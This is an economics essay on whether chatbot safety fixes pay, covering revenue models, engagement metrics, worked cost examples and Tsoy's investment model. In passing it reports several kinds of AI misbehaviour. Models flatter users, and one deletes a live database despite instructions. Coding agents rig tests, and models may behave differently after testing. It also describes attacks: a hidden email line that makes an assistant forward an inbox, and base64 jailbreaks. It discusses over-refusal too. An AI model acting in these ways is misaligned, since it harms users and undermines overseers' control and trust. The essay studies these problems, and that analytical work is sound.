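# Do Safety Fixes Pay? Commercial Incentives for and against Safer, More Controllable Chatbots

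## How chatbots make money and what a safety fix is

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and produce a reply one small piece at a time. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most widely used, in late 2022. Anthropic sells a rival called Claude, and Google sells Gemini. Character.AI and Replika instead offer companions, invented characters for the user to talk to.

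All of these products sometimes produce falsehoods, flatter people who need contradicting, or help someone commit fraud. Their makers can spend money to reduce such failures. Whether that spending is profitable depends a good deal on how the company makes money.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four lines of business: consumer subscriptions, advertising, products for companies, and usage fees from developers. Companion apps also make money from in-app purchases, where users pay extra for a particular feature. Replika at one point began charging for erotic messages, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The New York Times, 2025).

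More than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in twelve, now pay a flat monthly fee for a subscription, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). That count includes business accounts, so the share of people who pay out of their own pocket is lower. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its basic individual plan and $100 or $200 for heavier use, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's stock-market filing.

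Advertising helps pay for users who don't subscribe. The ads usually appear after ChatGPT's answer, and most advertisers pay by the click or by results, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the ad business had an annual run rate of $2 billion before the 2026 holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A run rate scales a short period's revenue up to a year, so a figure from a big shopping day may well overstate annual revenue. OpenAI's total run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. On those numbers, ads bring in about 4 to 6% of the total. That is between $1.70 and $2.50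 a year per weekly user, compared with $240 a year from a $20 monthly subscription.

The company that makes a model is the provider, and a company that builds its own product on that model is a downstream firm. Developers and businesses mostly pay providers by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens going into its mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, and $10 per million coming out; its Fable 5.1 costs five times as much. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and subscriptions made up the rest. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. A provider in that position has to worry about losing a single account, whereas a consumer chatbot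 loses its users a fraction of a per cent at a time.

### Why heavy use costs money

A chatbot has to compute each answer on expensive chips, whereas a website can show an existing page to another million people for very little. The cost of computing a model's answers is called the inference cost, and it grows with every question. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 57 cents for each dollar of revenue, though some of that went to things other than serving customers.

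Under a flat fee, the heaviest users can cost a company far more than they pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on several subscriptions and calculated that a $200 ChatGPT plan, used to its limit, could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). This is an extreme case, and OpenAI relies on most subscribers using far less.

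OpenAI's prices for developers allow a rough estimate of what free users cost it. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology blog 数码速览, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI lifted the cap on free text chats and made a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for free users. Developers were then paying $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for Luna, after an 80% price cut described in TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Suppose an answer runs to 500 tokens and requires the model to process 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation. At developer prices, that answer costs about 0.16 cents, so someone who asks five questions a day costs 24 cents a month, and someone who asks fifty costs $2.40. Ads bring in 14 to 21 cents a month for the average weekly user. These figures could be off by a lot, because OpenAI's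 own costs are presumably lower than its developer prices and heavy users see more ads than light ones. Even so, long free conversations seem to cost the company more than they bring in, unless they eventually lead to a subscription or many ad clicks.

This matters for safety because some fixes make people use the product less. When a subscriber on a flat fee or a free user who sees no ads ends a session early, the company saves money on computing, but when a customer who pays by the token does so, it loses a sale. If the user sees ads, the company saves on computing but loses chances to show them. A company also loses revenue when it bans customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

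### Engagement, and how companies measure it

Companies want people to keep coming back because regular users are the most likely to subscribe later and because investors watch the size of the audience. Engagement means how often and how long people use a product. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on the service, which had 20 million monthly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That average was higher than Instagram's 70 minutes and just below YouTube's 84.

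Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, and churn is the share who leave. If 100 people use a chatbot in January and 97 of them return in February, monthly retention is 97% and churn is 3%. Small differences in monthly churn compound. A change that adds one percentage point to churn every month loses about 11% of users over a year, not counting new ones, while a change that drives away 1% of users once loses only that 1%.

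OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which some of its researchers found odd. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson argued that people return because the product is useful. An internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

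Companies run A/B tests to find out how a change affects such numbers. They give randomly chosen users one version of a product and other users another, then compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI's engineers made many variants of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. They kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tested those on some users. People preferred the answers of one variant, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

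An A/B test can only detect what the company chose to measure, and it detects rare harm poorly. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a test group of 100,000. A version that doubled the number would affect another 70, too few to noticeably change the group's average return rate. Some of the people in crisis whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe came back every day for many hours, which looks like success in this kind of data.

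### What counts as a safety fix

A safety fix is any change meant to make a chatbot cause less harm. The main kinds work at different points in the product:

- Retraining alters the model itself. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.
- A filter leaves the model alone and checks what goes in or comes out. A second program might scan each answer and block one that contains instructions for suicide.
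- A usage limit restricts the time or the number of messages, say to an hour a day. ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break during a long session is a milder relative.
- An age check sorts users so that the company can treat children differently. Character.AI built a separate model for users under 18.
- An alert brings in another person. OpenAI added one for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves.
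- Withdrawal takes a model out of use. OpenAI decided to pull HH two days after releasing it to everyone.

These tools can serve three quite different aims, and whether a fix pays depends partly on which one it serves.

One aim of a safety fix is to protect the user. Much of the trouble with GPT-4o was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. For example, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. In such cases, the person at risk is also the customer, who can reward a safer product by staying but may also enjoy the flattery and leave when it stops.

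Another aim of safety fixes is to protect people other than the user. For example, a swindler might use a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners who may never have heard of the company behind it. A fix that prevents this makes the chatbot less useful to the swindler without benefiting any of the company's other users.

The remaining aim is controllability, which is how reliably a company can make its chatbot behave as the company specifies. One common failure is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, such as a refund policy that the shop does not have. Another is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. For example, a hidden line in an email might tell an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Buyers notice failures like these directly, especially downstream firms whose own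 names are on the product. Many are also hard-to-fix failures, which training and filters reduce but do not remove. OpenAI has acknowledged, for example, that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Controllability and safety overlap, but they aren't the same. A company with perfect control over its chatbot could use that control to flatter users, because flattery brings them back. Better control makes it cheaper both to protect users and to hook them.

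### How to work out whether a fix pays

A safety fix can make a chatbot less useful by causing over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process on a computer because the request contains the word "kill". Over-refusal is one part of the alignment tax, the loss of usefulness, speed or money that comes with making a model behave as intended.

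A fix also prevents losses. Expected liability is the probability of a legal claim or fine multiplied by the amount the company would have to pay, so a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment counts as $500,000. External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm the company does not pay for. The pensioner's lost savings are external harm unless a court, a regulator or an angry public makes the company pay for them.

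Putting these together gives one line of accounting:

change in profit = change in margin from users and prices + losses avoided − cost of building and running the fix

Margin is revenue minus the cost of serving the user. A safety fix can raise it if a more dependable chatbot attracts customers or commands a higher price, or lower it if over-refusal or a colder tone drives people away.

Suppose a hypothetical company has ten million users and earns a margin of $1 a month on each. A safety fix costs 2 cents a month per remaining user, including a share of the cost of building it, and drives away 1% of users. The company loses $100,000 a month in margin from the 100,000 users who leave and pays $198,000 for the fix for the 9.9 million who stay, a total of $298,000 a month. The fix cuts the monthly chance of a $50 million loss from 1% to 0.3%, which reduces the expected loss by $350,000 a month.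 If half of the loss falls on people who cannot recover it from the company, the company saves only $175,000 of that.

| Invented monthly amounts | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears half |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from users who leave | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Cost of the fix | −$198,000 | −$198,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | +$350,000 | +$175,000 |
| Change in profit | +$52,000 | −$123,000 |

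In both columns, the fix prevents the same amount of harm and leaves the company and the victims $52,000 better off in total. But in the right-hand column, the company pays for the fix and the victims get the benefit. With these numbers, the fix makes money for the company only if the company bears at least 85% of the loss.

The result is just as sensitive to users' reactions. If the company bears the whole loss, the fix stops being profitable once it drives away a little over 1.5% of users. If the fix attracted 1% more users, it would earn about $248,000 a month.

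The costs of the fix also come much sooner than its benefit. The company pays the $298,000 every month, and the lost users show up in the next retention report. The fix lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.7 percentage points a month, so it prevents one about every twelve years on average.

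## The argument that a chatbot nobody can control will not sell

Several writers on AI think that calculations like the invented one above leave out the biggest item, which is the sales a company loses because its chatbot is unreliable. In their view, companies will pay for controllability, as they do for speed, because customers want it.

The argument has four steps:

1. Customers, journalists and governments punish a company when its chatbot visibly misbehaves.
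2. The company cannot remove these failures cheaply.
3. Poor control therefore limits what the chatbot can earn.
4. The prospect of profit will therefore lead companies to fund research into control, and their chatbots will become safe as a result.

The first two steps could be true and the fourth false, which is roughly what the blogger Scott Alexander thought when ChatGPT came out.

### How the argument developed

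Alexander's 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten describes a routine in which a company releases a chatbot, journalists trick it into saying something racist, and the company withdraws it or promises to do better. OpenAI had tried hard to avoid this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Users still got ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car by writing the request in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits.

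Alexander expected such failures to persist for two reasons. The first was that training them away takes many examples. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model it was training to avoid violence. Alexander guessed that each further halving would take another 6,000, so cutting failures to a thousandth would take about 60,000 examples, and the rate would never reach zero. At ChatGPT's present size, one failure per million conversations would mean 1,200 failures a week if each weekly user had a single conversation. The second reason was that the goals of training conflict. Punishing unhelpful answers encourages a model to make things up, and punishing falsehoods can make it more offensive.

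These are claims about engineering, and Alexander did not expect the market to fix the problem. He predicted that OpenAI would solve "its immediate PR problem" by training away the thousands of tricks the public had found, and that it would have "no incentive to pivot until it starts failing". Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives an example of why claims about engineering and claims about incentives need separate treatment. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times the patients and fire four colleagues. Which happens depends on market incentives, however good the software is. Similarly, a company's inability to control its chatbot is little evidence of whether it would make money by trying harder.

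Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, was much more hopeful about the market in the Vox article *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023). OpenAI had just released GPT-4 after six months of safety work. In the company's own tests, the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Belfield credited much of ChatGPT's success to safety, since it had passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down. Meta, by contrast, had withdrawn Galactica, a model that invented academic papers, after three days, and a company can't make money from a model it has withdrawn. Belfield urged competitors to copy OpenAI's methods, which included removing toxic text from the training data, RLHF, monitoring users and paying for moderation.

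This comparison is fairly weak evidence that safety caused the success. Belfield acknowledged that ChatGPT also had a nice interface and remarkable word of mouth. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 and still declared its love for a journalist before threatening them. Belfield pointed out that it may have been an early version without the full safety training. But Microsoft responded by limiting the number of messages in a conversation and kept the product on the market, which is much cheaper than working out what causes such behavior.

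Two weeks after GPT-4's release, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* (2023) applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Alignment is the problem of making such a system act as intended. Aschenbrenner thought the press, employees, company boards and governments would block a powerful system unless its maker could show convincingly that it was safe. He expected the response to AI to be as clumsy and intense as the response to covid. In February 2020, people who were frightened of the virus despaired that nobody was paying attention, and a few weeks later America locked down.

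The argument doesn't require certainty that public resistance will block a system. If a system would earn $100 billion and has a 50% chance of being blocked, a solution that removes the resistance is worth an expected $50 billion to the company. But ordinary customers play only a small part in this argument. Aschenbrenner's version is largely a prediction that politics will make safety profitable, so a long period of weak regulation would refute it, but evidence that users enjoy flattery doesn't.

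A more modest version of the argument is that some safety methods will raise profits, even if others don't. A method is an alignment windfall, the reverse of an alignment tax, if a company expects it to help with alignment and also to raise profits within about a year. The standard example is RLHF, which made models both less offensive and much more pleasant to use. Another is breaking a research question into small steps that a user can check, as the research assistant Elicit does, since people who stake their reputations on an answer will pay for one they can verify. This implies that researchers can change what companies do by finding more methods like these, because a company chooses only among the methods it knows about.

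Anthropic's leaders have made the argument part of their business strategy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described competition from a cautious company as the start of a "race to the top" on safety in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024). Daniela Amodei, the president, said that "no one says 'we want a less safe product'" in the WIRED interview *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025). That is surely true, but customers may still buy a less safe product because it is cheaper, as many do with less comfortable aeroplane seats. OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed to have less faith in competition. In the month of Belfield's article, Fortune (2023) reported his warning that other developers would not put safety limits on their chatbots. Altman had an interest in making rivals look reckless, but his warning makes sense only if a chatbot without limits can find customers.

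### Customers punish the failures they can see

Nobody can punish a company for chatbot failures that go unnoticed. If a chatbot behaves as specified only where customers, journalists and testers happen to look, the company's control over it is apparent rather than real. Buyers struggle to tell such a chatbot from one that behaves as specified in every situation it meets, so they may end up paying for control that the company doesn't have.

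Suppose that an assistant misreads 50 of every 1,000 contracts, and that the client notices 30 of the mistakes. One possible fix removes all 30 visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones, leaving 20 that the client does not notice. Another removes 20 visible mistakes and all 20 hidden ones, leaving 10 that the client does notice. A client who judges the assistant by the mistakes they notice will prefer the first fix, even though it leaves twice as many.

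Training on human ratings can push a model the same way, because raters reward answers that look right to them. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that companies may also design weak safety tests so that their own models pass. The problem probably grows as models improve. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

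Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. A robot that ignored traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer for obvious failures, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address partly by using AI to detect it. Much of the disagreement about real control is over whether those detection methods will keep up with the deception.

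Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety helped decide which self-driving car companies survived. Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. But a regulator took away the licence, and a car crash is easy to blame on the car. They contrast self-driving cars with social media, where researchers still dispute whether the product caused the harm and where revenue did not push companies towards safety. When a chatbot deletes a customer's files, the harm is easy to trace to the product, as in a car crash, but if it slowly makes a lonely person lonelier, the cause is harder to establish, as with social media.

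Customers have little reason to punish a company for harm to outsiders. Kolt (2024), in the Washington University Law Review, argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they don't pay for such harm and because they are under pressure to outpace competitors. For the largest harms, even a perfect legal system couldn't make the company pay in full. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth $800 billion at the time, so its shareholders could lose at most 16% of the cost of the damage, far below the 85% share that made the fix profitable in the earlier hypothetical example.

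The usual reply is that governments can make companies bear more of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made that expensive. This reply keeps the prediction that companies will become safer but drops the claim that customers alone will make them do so.

Customers may also like the failure, as ChatGPT's users liked the flattering HH variant. Correcting it could then reduce engagement even if every user could see exactly what the chatbot was doing. A defender of the argument can answer that people tire of flattery, or that it embarrasses the company once the press notices. These are predictions about retention over months, which a test of a few days or weeks can't measure.

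A proper test of the first step would compare two chatbots of equal ability and price, one of which fails less often on checks that customers never see. If customers gradually move to the more reliable one, they are rewarding real control. If they leave the other one only after bad press, companies will learn to avoid bad press. If they prefer the chatbot whose failures flatter them, the first step is wrong for those customers.

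### Patching the visible cases

A company can stop a particular example of a failure without understanding the failure itself. If newspapers report that a chatbot explains how to hotwire cars when asked in base64, the company can train it to refuse requests in base64, then do the same when someone gets through with another code. Alexander expected OpenAI to continue this way until its chatbot met the usual standard of computer security, which spies and a few obsessives can break but everyone else accepts. That level of security might be enough for the chatbot to sell.

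How well patching works depends on how far each patch generalises. Alexander himself thought that punishing a model for saying "I love racism" would also make it less likely to say "I love sexism". If training on a few thousand cases prevents most of the others, patching will gradually fix the model. If each patch covers only its own case, the company will get good publicity, but the model will have nearly as many faults as before.

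Some failures may be impossible to fix inside the model. Someone could use the same persuasive email to advertise shoes or steal passwords, and the request doesn't give the model enough information to distinguish the two. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. If they are right, a company could spend a lot of money training its model to refuse fraudsters and get little except a model that refuses legitimate requests.

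The argument therefore applies only to failures that are too expensive to patch case by case but not too expensive to solve with research. A company will patch the easy ones and limit or tolerate the impossible ones.

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by editing files or placing orders, and they seem to have many reliability faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) splits reliability into four parts: consistent behaviour when a task is repeated, stability when conditions change slightly, well-judged confidence, and limited damage when something goes wrong. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved considerably more than overall reliability, which barely rose. This fits the claim that reliability is hard to improve, but it fits equally well with companies having spent their money on accuracy because accuracy sold. The measurements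 can't separate the two explanations.

It would help to test each new model on tricks that the press has already reported and on new ones of similar difficulty. If the failure rate falls only on the old tricks, the company has only made the model look more controllable. If it falls on both at little expense, users would benefit, but the second step of the argument would be weaker because the failures were cheap to remove.

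### Why business buyers may be different

The best reply to the worry about engagement is that business buyers have little use for an engaging chatbot. A company that wants software to process invoices cares whether they are processed correctly, not whether the software is charming. It often pays by the token, so it also prefers software that finishes quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

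Reliability matters much more for agents than for conversation because an agent's errors compound over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. It finishes a ten-step job correctly about 90% of the time but a hundred-step job only 37% of the time. If the company raises reliability to 99.9% per step, the hundred-step job succeeds 90% of the time. Few chat users would notice that improvement, but it lets the company sell agents for long jobs. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, which reduces the effect, but small differences in reliability still add up over long tasks.

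*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that people who build agents care about reliability. As their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The researchers surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies, and 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Canada's parliament that the main barrier to adopting AI in the wider economy is that people don't trust it or feel they can rely on it, according to openparliament.ca.

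So there is probably a good deal of money in better control. But buyers in the same survey manage without it by letting an agent read a system but not change it, testing its work in an isolated copy, or limiting its use to employees who can spot mistakes. One team's agents write bug reports for engineers and never touch the live product. These limits are costly because they require human involvement and rule out long tasks, but they let the provider sell an unreliable model today. Each buyer has to weigh the cost of the limits against the price of a better model, and may choose one that is more capable but no easier to control.

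Businesses can also misuse better control over chatbots. A debt collector may want an agent that keeps pressing people to pay, and a shop may want one that always steers customers to the most expensive option. The survey's low score for governance is consistent with buyers caring little about such harm, although the respondents were mostly thinking about how to get a product to work. Business demand gives AI companies a strong reason to prevent disobedience that costs the buyer money, as when a coding assistant from the firm Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. It gives them much less reason to prevent harm that the buyer asked for or will never hear about.

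The third step would gain support if customers gave agents longer tasks, removed human checks and spent more whenever a provider made its model more reliable but no more capable. It would lose support if customers kept the same limits on agents after such improvements, or if they regularly left a dependable provider for one with higher benchmark scores.

### Which research profit pays for

Even if better control sells, the research that produces it may have little to do with the worst dangers. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by research area. For each area, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. A selection of the areas shows a clear pattern, with one exception.

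| Research area | Share of papers | Commercial incentive, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Strong: makes models more helpful right away |
| Understanding a model's internal workings | 24% | Indirect: may lead to better models later |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 13% | Strong: allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | Moderate: helps satisfy regulators |
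| Tendencies to seek power | 4% | Weak: prevention may make agents less useful |
| Models made faulty on purpose, for study | 1% | Weak: may alarm the public and create legal risk |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% | Mixed: useful, but blame is hard to assign |

A company can have a financial reason not to study deliberately faulty models. If its own experiments show how its product could deceive people, a court may later be more likely to find the company negligent.

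The exception is research into models' internal workings, which produced many papers, 12 of them from Anthropic, even though the commercial benefit was distant. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than any general incentive. If so, Anthropic was spending investors' money on research it believed in, which is encouraging about Anthropic but is little guide to what a company with other beliefs would do.

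*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as persuasion, medical advice, hallucinations and copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the figure was only 6% for the universities, which don't sell chatbots. Lack of access to data about real users, which Strauss and colleagues also discuss, seems a likelier explanation for the universities. Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort, because companies keep some research secret. A company that had worked out how to reduce hallucinations, for example, might well not publish its method.

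This secrecy is a problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner observed in a footnote that if alignment methods become a key competitive advantage, companies may treat them as trade secrets. A company will be less willing to share a more profitable method with careless rivals, who need it most.

Supporters of for-profit safety often compare it to cybersecurity. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that companies act because of lawsuits, fines and nervous investors, and that a large security industry grew up once breaches became expensive. The comparison works well for failures that are frequent and survivable, because each breach gave companies a loss to measure and a reason to buy better protection. Companies can't learn this way from a disaster that has never happened, and the first one might be too large to learn from. Alexander hoped that the first few failures would be small, giving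 companies a chance to change course. Geoff Ralston, who invests in safety start-ups for a living, concedes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems.

However, agents are turning some distant dangers into problems that customers face now. A coding agent that rigs tests instead of solving the problem is deceiving a paying customer in a small way. Research that stops this may also help prevent larger deceptions. But the methods may not carry over, because this customer can eventually find out that the code doesn't work, while the worrying deceptions are the ones nobody discovers.

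Internal budgets would be better evidence about the fourth step than published papers. If the step is right, spending on work to prevent deception and rare disasters should grow along with revenue from agents, even at companies whose founders never cared much about these problems. If it grows only at companies like Anthropic, or only after a new law, then companies are spending out of conviction or because of regulation, rather than to sell a better chatbot.

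## Economic models of how much safety a company buys

The hypothetical company with ten million users had to accept or reject a single fix. Real companies also choose how much to spend on safety, because they can always pay for another thousand training examples. Economists study such choices by writing down each company's gains and costs, then working out what all the companies would do if they cared only about profit.

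Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this method to a provider that sells access to its language model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies. A chatbot makes each agency cheaper to run, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
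2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm adds safety training of its own, using examples from its own business.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone in the model anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the steps in reverse. A firm can't tell how much training is worth buying until it knows how lower costs would affect its sales.

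### The firm's choice

Each sale costs the firm

c = a + b / N^β

Here c is the cost per sale, and N is the effective number of safety training examples behind the chatbot. The symbol a stands for the costs that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that no training prevents. The accident penalty b is the extra cost per sale at the model's baseline safety (N = 1). The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as examples are added. Halving the extra cost takes twice as many examples if β is 1 and four times as many if β is 0.5.

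Two more symbols complete the calculation. Each example costs the firm λ, and A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. A is larger for firms that sell more. Accidents therefore reduce profit by Ab/N^β, and the firm keeps adding examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. That happens when N reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm buys k_m examples, minus whatever the provider has already supplied.

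Suppose β is 1, each training example costs $10, and A times b is $10 million. Then k_m is the square root of 1,000,000, or 1,000 examples. The firm spends $10,000 on training, and the remaining accidents cost it another $10,000. If the accident penalty doubles, perhaps because a regulator doubles the fines, k_m rises by 41% to 1,414. Accidents become 29% rarer, but each costs twice as much, so the total cost of accidents also rises by 41%. The firm doesn't double its training because each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

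Hard-to-fix failures have a small β. Keeping the other numbers the same gives the following:

| β | Spending on safety training | Accident losses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $63,000 | $126,000 |
| 0.25 | $208,000 | $833,000 |
| 0.05 | $299,000 | $6.0 million |
| 0.01 | $91,000 | $9.1 million |

As failures get harder to fix, the firm spends more on them up to a point, then mostly gives up and accepts the losses. A new method that raised β from 0.05 to 0.25 would save this firm about $5.2 million, many times what it was spending on examples. This gives some support to the claim that firms will pay for research into control because it is profitable. But this firm would pay for the method only because the accidents were costing it money. If they hurt other people instead, A times b would be small, and so would the firm's reward for the research.

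### Competition between firms

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally buy more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. When a firm makes its chatbot cheaper and safer, part of its gain comes from taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total profit.

The size of the effect depends on the number of firms and on γ, which measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, each dollar one firm gains from lower costs reduces the other four's combined profit by 57 cents, so the industry gains only 43 cents. The firm decides based on the full dollar, so if β is 1, it buys about 1.53 times as much training as would maximize industry profit.

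That may not be too much for society. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from the product. By that measure, the five firms buy about 97% of the best amount. With eight or more firms and the same γ, they would buy too much.

However, more competition doesn't always make each chatbot safer. Training costs the same whether a firm has a thousand customers or a million, and a firm with more rivals has fewer customers to spread that cost over. Going from two firms to five, again with γ at 0.5 and β at 1, lowers k_m by 17%.

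### Why the provider may do too little

Safety training by the provider helps every firm at once, but a firm's own examples are more relevant to its work. Tsoy assumes that n examples from the provider are worth n^ρ of a firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the five firms each want 1,000 effective examples at $10 each, as before. The provider can generate examples for 5 cents, ρ is 0.5, and the two sides have equal bargaining power. Tsoy's formulas then give these approximate results:

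| | Provider's examples | Provider's cost | Firms' total saving on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone together | 250,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Flat subscription fee | 62,500 | $3,125 | $12,500 |
| Per-token fee | 45,900 | $2,300 | $10,700 |

The provider pays for the training before it bargains with the firms, so each firm agrees to pay only half of what the training saves it. The firms would all be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more training, but each negotiates alone.

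Per-token fees make this worse because they raise the cost of every sale, so a firm that pays them loses some customers to its rivals. In the example, each dollar the provider collects costs the firm $1.17. The provider ends up with about 43 cents of each dollar of benefit, compared with 50 cents under a flat fee, so it has less reason to invest. A flat fee here means a lump sum that a business pays however much it uses the model, not a consumer's $20 plan. Businesses mostly pay by the token, so the weaker incentive is probably more common.

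In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make any chatbot less safe, because each firm adds enough of its own training to reach 1,000 effective examples. The provider affects the final level of safety only when it supplies more than the firms would have wanted, in which case they stop their own safety training. This can happen if the provider has many customers, since its return grows with their number.

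### Audits, fines and subsidies

A regulator could audit the provider and require a minimum amount of safety training. In the case above, requiring 250,000 examples would leave the provider and the firms together $3,125 better off than under the flat fee, but the chatbots would be no safer. To make them safer, the regulator would have to require more than a million examples, at a cost of over $50,000. A provider that couldn't recover this cost might leave the market. A minimum standard for the firms' finished chatbots would likewise have no effect below 1,000 effective examples, and a very strict one might lead firms not to use AI at all.

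Fines raise b, so they increase safety training and reduce profits. Subsidies lower λ, the cost of training. Halving λ has the same effect on k_m as doubling b, and it raises profits, but taxpayers have to fund it. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. All of these results assume perfect enforcement, including an audit that measures safety accurately.

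### When the maker is also the seller

In the main version of Tsoy's analysis, the provider is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation when they happen. That is a reasonable simplification for a company whose model a travel agency offers under its own name, but not for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

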